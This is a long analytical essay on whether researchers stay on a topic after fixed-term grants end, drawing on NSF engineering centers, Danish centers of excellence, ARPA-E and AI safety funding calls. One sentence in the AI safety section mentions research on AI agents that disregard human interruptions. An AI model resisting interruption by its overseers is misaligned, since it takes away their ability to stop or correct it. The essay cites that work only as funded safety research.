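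The assessment concluded that ARPA-E no longer needs to focus on solar panels and lithium-ion batteries because so many others now work on them. It recommended that the agency move on to harder problems, such as nuclear fusion and making steel and cement without carbon emissions, where few companies could take over the work if ARPA-E stopped funding it.

Companies between a working prototype and a commercial product also have few other sources of money. Since 2020, ARPA-E has given further funding to past award winners at this stage through its SCALEUP program, and the assessment recommended tripling the program's budget from about $40 million a year to $120 million. By funding past winners again, ARPA-E acknowledges that a fixed-term grant followed by a handover often isn't enough.

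Even the extra money from SCALEUP may not be enough to keep a company in business. Natron Energy, a sodium-ion battery company, received $19.9 million from the program in 2020. In 2024 it announced plans for a $1.4 billion factory in North Carolina, but it could not find the investors and closed in 2025. Its engineers may have taken what they knew about sodium batteries to other companies, or gone back to working on lithium. Popp and colleagues found that ARPA-E grant holders at universities published closer to their grant's topic after winning, but there is no comparable record for people at companies like Natron.

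## NSF centers and other fixed-term initiatives after their last grant

University research centers are easier to follow than companies like Natron after their funding ends, because most keep a name, a director and a place on campus. NSF has funded one group of centers, the Engineering Research Centers, since 1985. In each center, engineers from several disciplines work with students and companies to develop a whole system, such as computer-guided surgery. NSF's funding for each center has a planned end date, as DARPA's programs do. But while DARPA looks for someone else to take over the work, NSF expects the center to stay open and find other money.

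NSF's calls specified this way of working more than a subject, and applicants proposed their own technology. The centers are therefore better evidence of whether an organization can outlast a large grant than of what happens to a topic when targeted funding ends. Researchers who chose their own topic probably have more reason to stay with it than those who followed a funder's call.

### Ten years of money and a planned exit

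NSF supported the early centers for up to 11 years and those founded from 1998 on for up to 10. Its money typically made up a third to half of a center's budget. The rest came from other agencies, companies and the university.

Most of the first directors expected to win a second award and made few other plans, according to the ERC Association's *NSF Program Management*, a chapter in a history of the program. NSF began to require plans for self-sufficiency, and in 1994 it began reducing its payments in a center's last two years. It first set each of those payments at about 80% of the previous year's, and later lowered the rate to 67%. At the lower rate, a center that received $4 million in year eight would get $2.7 million in year nine, $1.8 million in year ten, and then nothing. NSF wanted centers to spend this money first on graduate students, so the students could finish their dissertations.

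The program's advice to center directors became more urgent over time. The ERC Association's *Graduation and Sustainability Strategies* tells them to start planning for the end of NSF funding by year three and to have a business plan by year five. The association's *Life After NSF* recommends asking the university for permanent funding in years four to six, while enthusiasm for the center is still high, because it may have faded by year ten.

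NSF's Science and Technology Centers also received ten-year awards, with a renewal review in the fourth year. Mervis reported in *Panel Refines NSF Centers* that, while NSF was planning the centers, a National Academy of Sciences panel advised it to stop funding each one after nine years and not to require industry support. Engineering centers could turn to companies that were already paying members. Basic science centers may have no such members, so it would be risky to assume that they would survive as often.

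### How many centers survived

Williams and Lewis (2010), in *Post-Graduation Status of National Science Foundation Engineering Research Centers*, surveyed the directors of all 33 centers that had completed their NSF support, and 26 replied. Of the 33 centers, 27 (82%) were still working units on their campuses. By 2019 the figure was 39 of 47 (83%), according to the ERC Association's *Major Impacts on Academic Engineering*.

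Two of the 27 centers counted as survivors had shrunk to one or two professors. But the six "disbanded" centers included MIT's first biotechnology center, which had merged into a second one. NSF funded the second center for another ten years, and it was among the 27 survivors.

The 82% also leaves out centers that NSF closed early. NSF founded 21 centers between 1985 and 1990, but three failed their third-year reviews and NSF terminated another for malfeasance. Of the 17 that completed their terms, 11 were still open in 2010, which is 65% of the 17 and 52% of the original 21. A funder deciding whether to launch a similar program would want the 52% figure, since it can't know in advance which centers will pass their reviews.

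All 16 of the later centers were still open in 2010, but they had been without NSF support for about five years or less. The 2019 count suggests that few of them closed later. Eight of the 47 centers had closed by then, two more than in 2010, although the 47 include 14 centers whose NSF support ended between the two counts.

Something other than age may therefore explain why the early centers did worse. Williams and Lewis suggest that these centers lost time competing for second awards. Ten of the 13 eligible centers founded from 1985 to 1988 applied, three won, and only MIT's completed another full term. But no center founded in 1986 won a second award, and all five that completed their terms were still open in 2010. Another possibility is that some early centers worked on technologies that had matured by the time NSF stopped paying.

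### What the surviving centers had in common

Successful centers tended to have a committed university, a core of interested professors, continuing support from companies, good leaders, and a plan that many people had helped to write. Williams and Lewis call this a qualitative judgment, and they found no single factor that determined whether a center succeeded. They also had little information from the less successful centers, so although professors had helped with the planning at 96% of the surviving centers, they may have done so just as often at the centers that closed.

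Williams and Lewis compare the plans of the ten centers that seemed most successful with those of the eight that had the most difficulty. Eight of the ten had planned to carry on much as before, compared with three of the eight. This might mean that a center should build on what it does best, or equally that centers with good prospects saw no need to change while those in trouble had to try something else.

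Support from universities or states offers a somewhat better test, because the ERC Association's history records what 12 of the early centers were receiving around the time NSF funding ended. Four had money or a firm pledge, and all four were still open in 2010. Of the eight with no direct support, four had closed. With so few centers, this could be chance. If the money had made no difference, all four closures would still have fallen among the eight unsupported centers about 14% of the time. Universities may also have chosen to support the centers they expected to last.

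A center's survival can depend on who controls its money. The University of Colorado's center, which worked on using light to process information, planned to support itself with royalties from its inventions. For several years after NSF support ended in 1998, it ran on about $30,000 a year. In 2005 the royalties passed $1 million, and the dean of engineering canceled the agreement that had reserved them for the center, which closed while its inventions were earning more than ever.

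When NSF support ended for a center in Minnesota, its director resigned and shut it down. It reopened after the companies on its advisory board asked the university to find a new director. The center later merged with a materials laboratory and was still running in 2019.

### What the centers cut

More than 70% of the surviving centers had less money than before. Their budgets averaged about $6 million a year, but a few very large centers raised the average, and the median was about $2 million.

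Education programs for people outside the center were among the first activities to end. Two-thirds of the centers planned to end their programs for schools, teachers and visiting undergraduates, and about 60% eliminated the post of education director. NSF had paid for things that other funders seldom supported, including long-term research, technicians and equipment maintenance. Centers also lost the prestige of the NSF name, and some companies asked why NSF was abandoning a center if its research was so good.

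At 57% of the centers, directors had difficulty keeping professors interested during the transition, often because the centers no longer had large blocks of money to share. Even so, just under half of the surviving centers ended up with fewer professors. Some grew by recruiting people from other disciplines, so a stable number of professors does not mean that the same people stayed.

Most centers took on more short-term, applied projects as they came to rely on companies, much as the researchers in Babina's study did after federal cuts. Yet only a few directors reported a decline in fundamental research across disciplines. That is hard to reconcile with the smaller budgets and with Williams and Lewis's own conclusion that basic research was among the most vulnerable activities.

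The directors' answers may be too favorable. NSF paid for the survey, and nearly all the respondents were running the centers they described. Williams had helped run one of the centers, and NSF thought directors would be more candid with him for that reason. Lewis, the program's longtime communications contractor, later wrote its history with Lynn Preston, who had led the program at NSF for many years (Preston and Lewis, *University Perspective*).

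An outside research institute, SRI International, had reached a gloomier conclusion in 2000: most centers stayed open, but few seemed able to keep all or nearly all of the features NSF wanted. Williams and Lewis found that 23 of the 27 survivors had kept the main features, such as research across disciplines and the involvement of students and companies. The two results are closer than they sound because SRI set a higher standard and studied only the earlier centers.

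SRI also warned that strong industry support could harm a center, while Williams and Lewis associate it with survival. Both may be right, because companies can keep a center open while moving it away from the long-term research that NSF had paid for.

### When a center survives but its subject changes

Among the surviving centers, 72% reported changes in their overall field or industry since NSF support ended. More than 80% had started new research programs, and about half had changed their main lines of research. Many of these changes were probably sensible responses to new discoveries, but they make the 82% survival rate a poor measure of how many topics survived.

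The University of Florida's center began in 1994 with research on particles, including how to handle them and treat particle waste. In 2000 it added research on nanotechnology and biology, which was attracting national interest, and it later won state money for medical and security sensors. Williams and Lewis credit these changes with helping the center survive. By 2010 it had about $2 million a year, a third of its earlier funding. Some of that came from fees for using its equipment. Some of its researchers had also won a new NSF award for a joint center with Columbia University, and NSF can count a center as "self-sustaining" even if it still receives NSF money.

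Mississippi State University's center grew after its last grant. It had used computers to simulate physical processes such as the flow of air, and after 2001 it became a group of five centers that shared high-performance computers. Its budget rose from about $17 million to almost $50 million, and its work spread to vehicles, agriculture and satellite data. The organization and its simulation method survived, but only a count of papers or projects would show how much of the original research continued.

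The center at North Carolina State University closed, but much of what it had built remained. It had developed ways of processing silicon wafers one at a time to make computer chips. By the late 1990s, most of the industry had adopted such techniques, and chip companies were losing interest in further university research on silicon. The center's researchers tried and failed to win a large grant for molecular devices.

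The North Carolina center's laboratories became a shared facility for making very small devices. The additional faculty posts it had brought still existed in 2010, and its former members held individual grants from NSF and the chip industry. In a count of surviving centers, this case is a failure and Florida's is a success. Yet both succeeded if the aim was to keep skilled people and equipment working in a broad field. It is unclear whether either succeeded in continuing research on its original topic, though North Carolina had less need to because companies were already using the results.

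### Denmark's Centers of Excellence

The Danish National Research Foundation has funded Centers of Excellence since the early 1990s. It selects them without regard to subject, so, like the American centers, they show what happens to topics that researchers chose themselves. The early centers received funding for about five years and could win up to five more.

The Danish National Research Foundation normally follows its centers only while they are active, as its *Do Centers of Excellence create lasting value for posterity?* (2023) acknowledges. So it commissioned Alnor, Schneider and Degn (2023) to look back at the oldest ones in *Centers of Excellence from the Danish National Research Foundation 1993-2005*. They surveyed the leaders of 60 centers, of whom 32 replied, and interviewed 28 people connected with nine centers. They did not count how many centers were still open, but their interviews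 give a good idea of what lasted.

| Subject of the center | Second grant? | What outlasted the money |
|---|---|---|
| The philosopher Søren Kierkegaard | Yes | The center itself, with state funding, and a 55-volume edition of his writings with commentary |
| Labor markets | No | Former junior staff in influential positions |
| Theoretical computer science | Yes | A strong group in the university department, and later centers |
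| Biological sequences | Yes | The center for a time, then part of a new university department |
| Muscles | Yes | Research groups and centers led by former members |
| Combinatorial chemistry | Yes | A method that contributed to a Nobel Prize in 2022 |
| Population research | No | Data still in use, and a later center on the same subject |
| Experimental bioinformatics | Yes | Posts in the host department |
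| Quantum optics | Yes | Equipment and research groups |

The chemistry center, at the Carlsberg Research Laboratory, is the best example of a topic that became much more important than the organization that studied it. About 8 of the center's 99 papers were among the most-cited 10% in the database, slightly fewer than expected for an average set of papers. But one of the center's papers helped to found "click chemistry", a way of joining molecules that researchers now use to develop drugs and materials. The center's leader, Morten Meldal, shared the Nobel Prize for it.

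Most of the people Alnor and colleagues interviewed remembered the end of the grant as difficult. Some centers had become "islands", whose members had strong bonds with each other but few ties to the rest of the university, which made it harder for them to rejoin ordinary departments. The labor market center, which was in a separate location, had this problem. Its data were also expensive to maintain after the grant ended. Centers that kept applying for other money throughout the grant seem to have had an easier time.

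In the survey, two-thirds of center leaders said they had little or no difficulty finding outside money to continue the research, while a quarter said it was difficult. Nearly all said other academics were still paying attention to their center's work in 2023. Alnor and colleagues caution that few people replied and many were recalling events from 20 years earlier. Leaders whose research had faded may also have been less likely to answer.

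*Lasting Value from DNRF Centers of Excellence* (2023), the Danish National Research Foundation's account of its own centers, describes how early centers helped build Danish strength in quantum science, catalysis and economics. For instance, a center founded in 1993 started work that led to models Denmark now uses for economic and climate policy. The foundation chose these cases because their contributions were obvious, so they have the same bias as the histories of famous DARPA programs. The benefits could take decades to appear, as with speech recognition. Denmark's early quantum research attracted little public attention for years before quantum computers became a national priority.

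### Permanent posts, shared facilities or a longer grant?

The American centers were all funded for 10 or 11 years, so the length of the grant cannot explain why some closed and others grew. Length may still matter. If NSF had funded half of them for only three years, many of those might never have become established enough to survive.

The Danish cases vary more. The two centers that did not win a second grant still left behind trained people, and one also left data and a successor center, so five years was evidently enough for some lasting results. But both centers studied society, and social researchers can often continue with existing records and modest funds. A center for muscle research or quantum optics might have left much less.

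Researchers value long grants highly. When Alnor and colleagues asked which features of the grant had mattered most for the centers' results, 23 of the 25 who answered mentioned its length. However, the question gave length as an example, and it was about research during the grant, not survival afterward. In the American survey, 60% of the centers considered ten years long enough to change how a university does engineering. Their main complaint was that the funding then ended so abruptly.

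Permanent posts explain more of what happened at individual centers. In North Carolina, professors hired with the center's help were still doing research there a decade after NSF stopped funding it. Two Danish centers lasted partly as posts or a department at their universities. A professor with a university salary does not have to leave when a grant ends, as the evidence on funding gaps also suggested.

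But a permanent post keeps professors at the university while leaving them free to change subjects, as the grant holders in RoRI's study gradually did. Shared facilities may not stay on the topic either, because a facility that depends on fees has to follow its customers' interests. North Carolina's laboratories survived by serving any researcher who needed to make small devices, and Florida's center charged outsiders to use its equipment. A dataset or instrument built for one subject ties researchers more closely to that subject, but it needs continued funding, as the labor market researchers found.

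Whether people and organizations last after a grant ends probably depends more on posts and facilities than on the grant's length, though no one has compared similar centers with and without posts and facilities. The case is weaker for topics, because universities tend to create posts in fields they expect to grow, so some of those topics would have lasted anyway.

Even permanent funding can shrink. The University of Maryland's center, one of the first that NSF funded, won its own line in the state budget, originally worth $600,000 a year. Yet the center has often absorbed more than its share of university cuts, and by 2014 its staff had been shrinking for a decade.

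## What the evidence predicts for AI safety funding calls

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Much of it is alignment research, which is about making AI follow people's intentions and stay under their control. Since 2015, funders have used several targeted calls to draw more researchers into the field.

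### Three calls for proposals

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, ran an early funding call for AI safety research. In January 2015 Elon Musk promised the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and it set aside $6 million of this for a grant competition. Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker, added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. The institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to pay them about $7 million over up to three years (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). The institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* page lists the program as completed and gives a total of $6.5 million.

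Many of the three-year projects received only about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected a single graduate student to cost. The institute had told finalists that proposals for under $100,000 were more likely to be funded. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew, and Open Philanthropy suspected that pressure to keep budgets low was part of the reason. It also noticed that few of the winners worked on deep learning, the technique behind today's leading AI systems.

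In February 2023, NSF opened a larger call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*. The agency planned to spend $20 million over two years on about 18 awards, each worth up to $1.5 million and lasting up to four years. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million. In the first round, NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects. The call has closed, but some of its money is still being spent. A second-round award for testing self-driving software runs until September 2027, according to CPS-VO, a website for researchers who study computer-controlled physical systems.

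A third call, OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, was announced in December 2023 and offered $10 million in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Part of the money came from Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive. Graduate students could win one-year fellowships of $150,000, which OpenAI hoped to continue if the first year went well. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI asked winners for a short email every quarter.

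Applications for OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants were due on February 18, 2024 (Aschenbrenner, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, 2023). Three months later, OpenAI no longer had a separate superalignment team and said its other research teams would take on the work (Axios, *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024). By then, the winners had probably held their grants for only a couple of months.

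### An unplanned end to funding

The FTX Future Fund was the charity of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. It started in February 2022 and by the middle of that year had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including 76 in AI worth about $20 million. FTX went bankrupt in November. The fund's staff resigned and wrote that it could not honor "many committed grants" (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*).

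Some university researchers never received the money the fund had promised them. Others tried to pay back their grants before a court could order them to, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report. This was worse than an ordinary funding gap, because a researcher whose grant expires normally keeps what the grant has already paid for.

Replacement money was limited. Open Philanthropy spent $753,162 on career transition plans for individuals who had lost FTX grants. It declined to replace the FTX money lost by AI Safety Camp, a training program for newcomers, according to *Funding case AI Safety Camp 10*. In 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund, another source of safety grants, put on hold about 40% of the grants it considered worth funding because it was unsure of its own income, according to *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*.

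The collapse is a poor test of whether people stay on a topic without money, because ChatGPT came out in the same month and interest in AI soared. A researcher who kept working on AI safety in 2023 may have done so because the subject had become important to employers and other funders.

### What became of the recipients

Open Philanthropy reviewed the Future of Life Institute's grants a year and a half after the projects began. By then the recipients had published 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organized or attended 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy didn't count how many people stayed in the field. It was too early to do so, because most of the projects would receive money for another one or two years, according to the institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017).

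Retention rates for these calls are hard to find. The careers of a few well-known recipients aren't enough to estimate one, just as histories of famous DARPA programs aren't enough to estimate one for DARPA.

The review is more useful on who the recipients were. Open Philanthropy thought nine of the 37 projects were promising and unlikely to have happened without the call, and that another four were particularly likely to help the field grow. Eight grants went to people or organizations in the effective altruism community, which had long been interested in AI risk, and these recipients might well have done similar work without the money. Open Philanthropy had little confidence in these judgments because it had not examined the projects in depth.

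The institute held a second round in 2018, with $2 million for ten researchers, according to *Future of Life Institute*, an archived Wikipedia article. Even if all ten had been among the 37 first-round recipients, the other 27 would have had to find funding elsewhere or do without.

### Who will apply

Myers's work on NIH calls suggests that most applicants to a safety call will already work close to its topic. They will include machine learning researchers who study reliability, engineers who check control software, and people who already think of themselves as safety researchers.

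NSF's first awards fit this prediction. Most of the 11 projects are about robots, vehicles, power grids or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. NSF had asked for safety guarantees backed by mathematics or rigorous testing, and engineers in these areas were used to providing them. Only two project titles refer to AI that generates text or other content, although ChatGPT had been out for months when the call opened. The list of awards doesn't show who else applied, though, and the panels may have turned down more unusual proposals.

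Selection can also work against outsiders who do apply. In *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*, a grantmaker who funds research on AI that lets people correct it marks down applications that read as though a language model wrote them. The grantmaker regrets that this makes it harder to fund brilliant outsiders who don't know the field well enough to write a convincing proposal. A funder that welcomes newcomers, as OpenAI did, may therefore attract many but fund few.

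Some calls do attract a wider range of applicants. The Alignment Project, which the British government's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025, received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and funded 60 projects in its first round. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the winners include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives shape behavior.

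### How far newcomers will move

A safety call should change most winners' topics a little, as British thematic grants did, and outsiders' topics more, as ARPA-E's grants did.

Even the outsiders may keep their methods. The economists are applying a theory they already know to a new subject. An analyst comparing the words in their papers might find a big change, even though the economists could return to their old subjects without having forgotten anything.

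Small grants probably shift researchers' topics only slightly. A professor who gets $60,000 a year can't rebuild a laboratory around AI safety and may add a side project instead. Myers estimated that even a modest change of topic requires a fourfold increase in expected funding. OpenAI's largest grants might have offered that much, but the Future of Life Institute's typical grants almost certainly did not.

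Some recipients won't change what they work on. After reviewing the 2015 grants, Open Philanthropy worried more than before about proposals that mention safety but continue work the researchers would have done anyway. NSF tried to prevent this in 2023 by excluding projects that would improve safety only as a side effect of better accuracy. The rule probably helped, but it applied to proposals, which researchers can change more easily than their research.

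Relabeling is also hard to spot from publications. The Future of Life Institute's list for 2016 includes "Safely Interruptible Agents", which is plainly safety research on training AI systems to disregard interruptions by people. It also includes a paper on the Fourier analysis of hash functions, which the institute valued because the method might help people verify what a system does. A topic similarity score would probably place that paper far from AI safety. Its authors may have been laying foundations for safety work or continuing their usual research, and we could not tell which from the score.

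### How much of the shift will last

If AI safety funding calls work like British thematic grants and NIH calls, much of the average shift in recipients' research toward AI safety will fade within a few years unless they find other funding. Studies of those earlier programs can't show how many individual newcomers will stay in the field.

Judging by the Swedish calls, part of the lasting effect may come from applicants who didn't win. The Alignment Project turned down about 740 applications, so a small change among those applicants could matter more than a large one among the 60 winners. In 2015, Open Philanthropy gave extra money partly so that rejections would not discourage talented people from working on AI safety. Some rejected applicants, though, may already have been moving toward AI safety.

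How a funder pays out grants may also affect who stays. The Future of Life Institute issued its multi-year grants as a series of one-year grants, and some recipients said this made it harder to plan and hire. When NIH grants lapsed, graduate students and postdocs were the most likely to leave. A professor who could not promise a student a second year of funding might have had nobody left to continue the safety work.

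### If other funders or employers take over

In 2015, AI safety had few funders, like kidney research in Denmark. Open Philanthropy described the institute's call as the first to seek out mainstream academic work on the subject. By 2026, researchers had more places to apply for their next grant. When more replacement money is available, more recipients should stay in the field, but their staying will be weaker evidence of the original grant's effect.

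Unlike the FTX Future Fund, which depended on a single fortune, the AI Safety Fund has several backers, and it shows how such a program can survive the loss of one organization. AI companies and philanthropists set it up in late 2023 with more than $10 million. The Meridian Institute, which managed it, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, took over. The fund then announced more than $5 million for 11 new recipients, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

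Employers can also keep people on the topic, but may change the work they do on it. When American researchers lost federal money, those who turned to companies published less basic science. A safety researcher who joins an AI company might spend more time testing its next product and less on general theory, and might publish little of either. In a count of university papers, that person would appear to have left the field.

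### Where AI safety differs from biomedicine and energy

Most of the evidence comes from biomedicine, energy and European universities, where starting a new topic is often expensive. An economist or mathematician can begin work on alignment with a laptop. This should make it easier to attract newcomers but harder to keep them, because a theorist can return to their previous topic while giving up very little.

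The end of a grant may be even more final for experimental AI safety work than for biomedicine, because researchers who experiment on large AI models need a great deal of computing power, which they often rent. A biologist may still have a microscope when a grant runs out, but a student who has spent the money on rented computing has no equipment left. OpenAI set aside half of its 2024 student fellowship for computing and other research costs. It acknowledges in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that independent researchers often find it difficult to do work that requires the most advanced models. Its 2026 fellows receive credits for using its models but no access to its internal systems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*.

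AI researchers publish results quickly. Some recipients of the 2015 grants had papers at major conferences within about a year of starting. An analyst could measure persistence sooner than in biomedicine, with less risk of counting delayed papers as new work. But research topics also change quickly. The 2015 winners included few deep learning researchers, and within a decade deep learning had become central to the field. OpenAI says that it still doesn't know which approaches to alignment will last. This suggests that fewer people will stay on the exact topic of a call, even if many remain in AI safety.

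Hiring by companies can keep researchers in AI safety or draw them away. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer fellowships or student research programs in AI, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026), and these may give newcomers a way to continue after a grant. But companies also want machine learning researchers for work unrelated to safety. These researchers may earn much more by going back to an old topic, and they need few new skills to do so.

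The number of funders suggests that more people will stay in the field. The Alignment Project has £27 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to health research and to reducing the risks of AI, but had not said how quickly it would spend the money. DARPA and NSF are planning a joint forum to fund university projects, according to Granted AI's *DARPA NSF AI Forge RFI*.

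These funding sources are not fully independent, because Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences have all supported both the Alignment Project and the AI Safety Fund. Some of them also employ safety researchers, so a downturn in the AI industry could reduce grants and jobs at the same time. Competition for grants is also strong. The Alignment Project funded at most 7.5% of applications, compared with about 12% for the Future of Life Institute in 2015 and 13% for NIH research grants in 2025.

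These differences suggest that people who enter AI safety are more likely to stay in the broad field than the biomedical evidence implies, provided that companies and donors keep funding it. They are probably less likely to stay on the specific problem a call named. Nobody has measured either tendency, and the balance between them could differ between theorists and experimenters.

### The cost of adding a researcher

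Suppose a $10 million call funds 40 researchers. Thirty are new to AI safety and would not have entered the field without the call, while the other ten would have stayed in it anyway. The table shows the cost per newcomer who stays, at three retention rates. It also shows a less favorable case in which only ten of the 40 are new, which might happen if most applicants already work close to the topic.

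| Newcomers who stay | Researchers added, 30 newcomers | Cost of each | Researchers added, 10 newcomers | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | $3.3 million | 1 | $10 million |
| 30% | 9 | $1.1 million | 3 | $3.3 million |
| 50% | 15 | $0.7 million | 5 | $2 million |

The retention rates in the table are invented, and none of the evidence shows which is most likely. But the table shows that recruiting matters as much as retention. A call that recruits 30 newcomers and keeps 10% of them adds three people, the same as a call that recruits ten and keeps 30%.

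The assumption that no newcomer would have entered without the call is generous in a growing field. Let *B* be the budget, *N* the number of newcomers, *s* the share of them who stay, and *c* the share who would have ended up in the field anyway. Then

cost per added researcher = *B* / (*N* × (*s* − *c*))

If *c* is 10%, the call with 30 newcomers adds nobody at the lowest retention rate. At 30% retention it adds six people for about $1.7 million each, and at 50% it adds 12 for about $0.8 million each. A funder that counted everyone who stayed would overestimate how many people the call added.

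Other changes to the assumptions make the call look better. If it also attracted 300 unsuccessful applicants, and 1% of them took up AI safety because of it, that would add three researchers, doubling the worst-case total for 30 newcomers. The calculation also leaves out the value of the research done during the grants. If the funder would have paid $6 million for that research alone, only the other $4 million counts as the cost of recruiting people, or about $0.4 million for each of nine lasting additions.

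None of these figures includes the cost of employing people afterwards. Someone has to pay newcomers' salaries for as long as they stay in AI safety, so a funder that wants its call to have lasting effects may need to set aside money for this in later budgets.

### Whether persistence should be the goal

In its 2023 call, NSF said the program would succeed if developers could explain why their systems were safe to use in unpredictable conditions and support the explanation with rigorous evidence. Researchers could meet that goal and then all move on to other topics. If they had answered the question, keeping them on it would waste their time and the funder's money. The North Carolina center's research on silicon wafers ended in much the same way.

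The case for prioritizing results over careers is stronger if time is short. When OpenAI announced its grants in 2023, it thought that AI systems far more capable than people could arrive within ten years. Suppose each of the 40 recipients in the example spends half their time on the project for three years. The call then pays directly for 60 person-years of work. If nine newcomers stay full time, they will need almost seven more years to do the same amount. A funder that expects the important decisions about AI within three years should care more about what recipients find out during the grant than about what they do afterwards.

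A researcher who leaves the field may also be useful. Someone who spends three years on AI safety and then joins a team that builds AI models might bring better ways of testing them, but a persistence study would record that person as a loss. The same researcher might only help the team build more powerful models faster, and nobody seems to have followed enough people to say which is more common.

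But many problems in AI safety have to be solved more than once, because a method for checking one kind of system may not work on the next. New researchers can learn the subject, but experienced ones can respond sooner and train others. Open Philanthropy gave to the 2015 call mainly to help the field grow, and that goal depends heavily on whether people stay. NSF defined success by a result, but it also said it wanted to create a community of researchers.

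Answering a research question and enlarging a field call for different grants. To get an answer, a funder can pay the people best placed to find it, most of whom probably work on the topic already. To enlarge the field, it has to accept more newcomers, whose first papers may be weaker, and help them find their next grant or job. Funders who want both could split the budget, then judge the first part by whether developers use the results and the second by how many newcomers are still in the field after five years.
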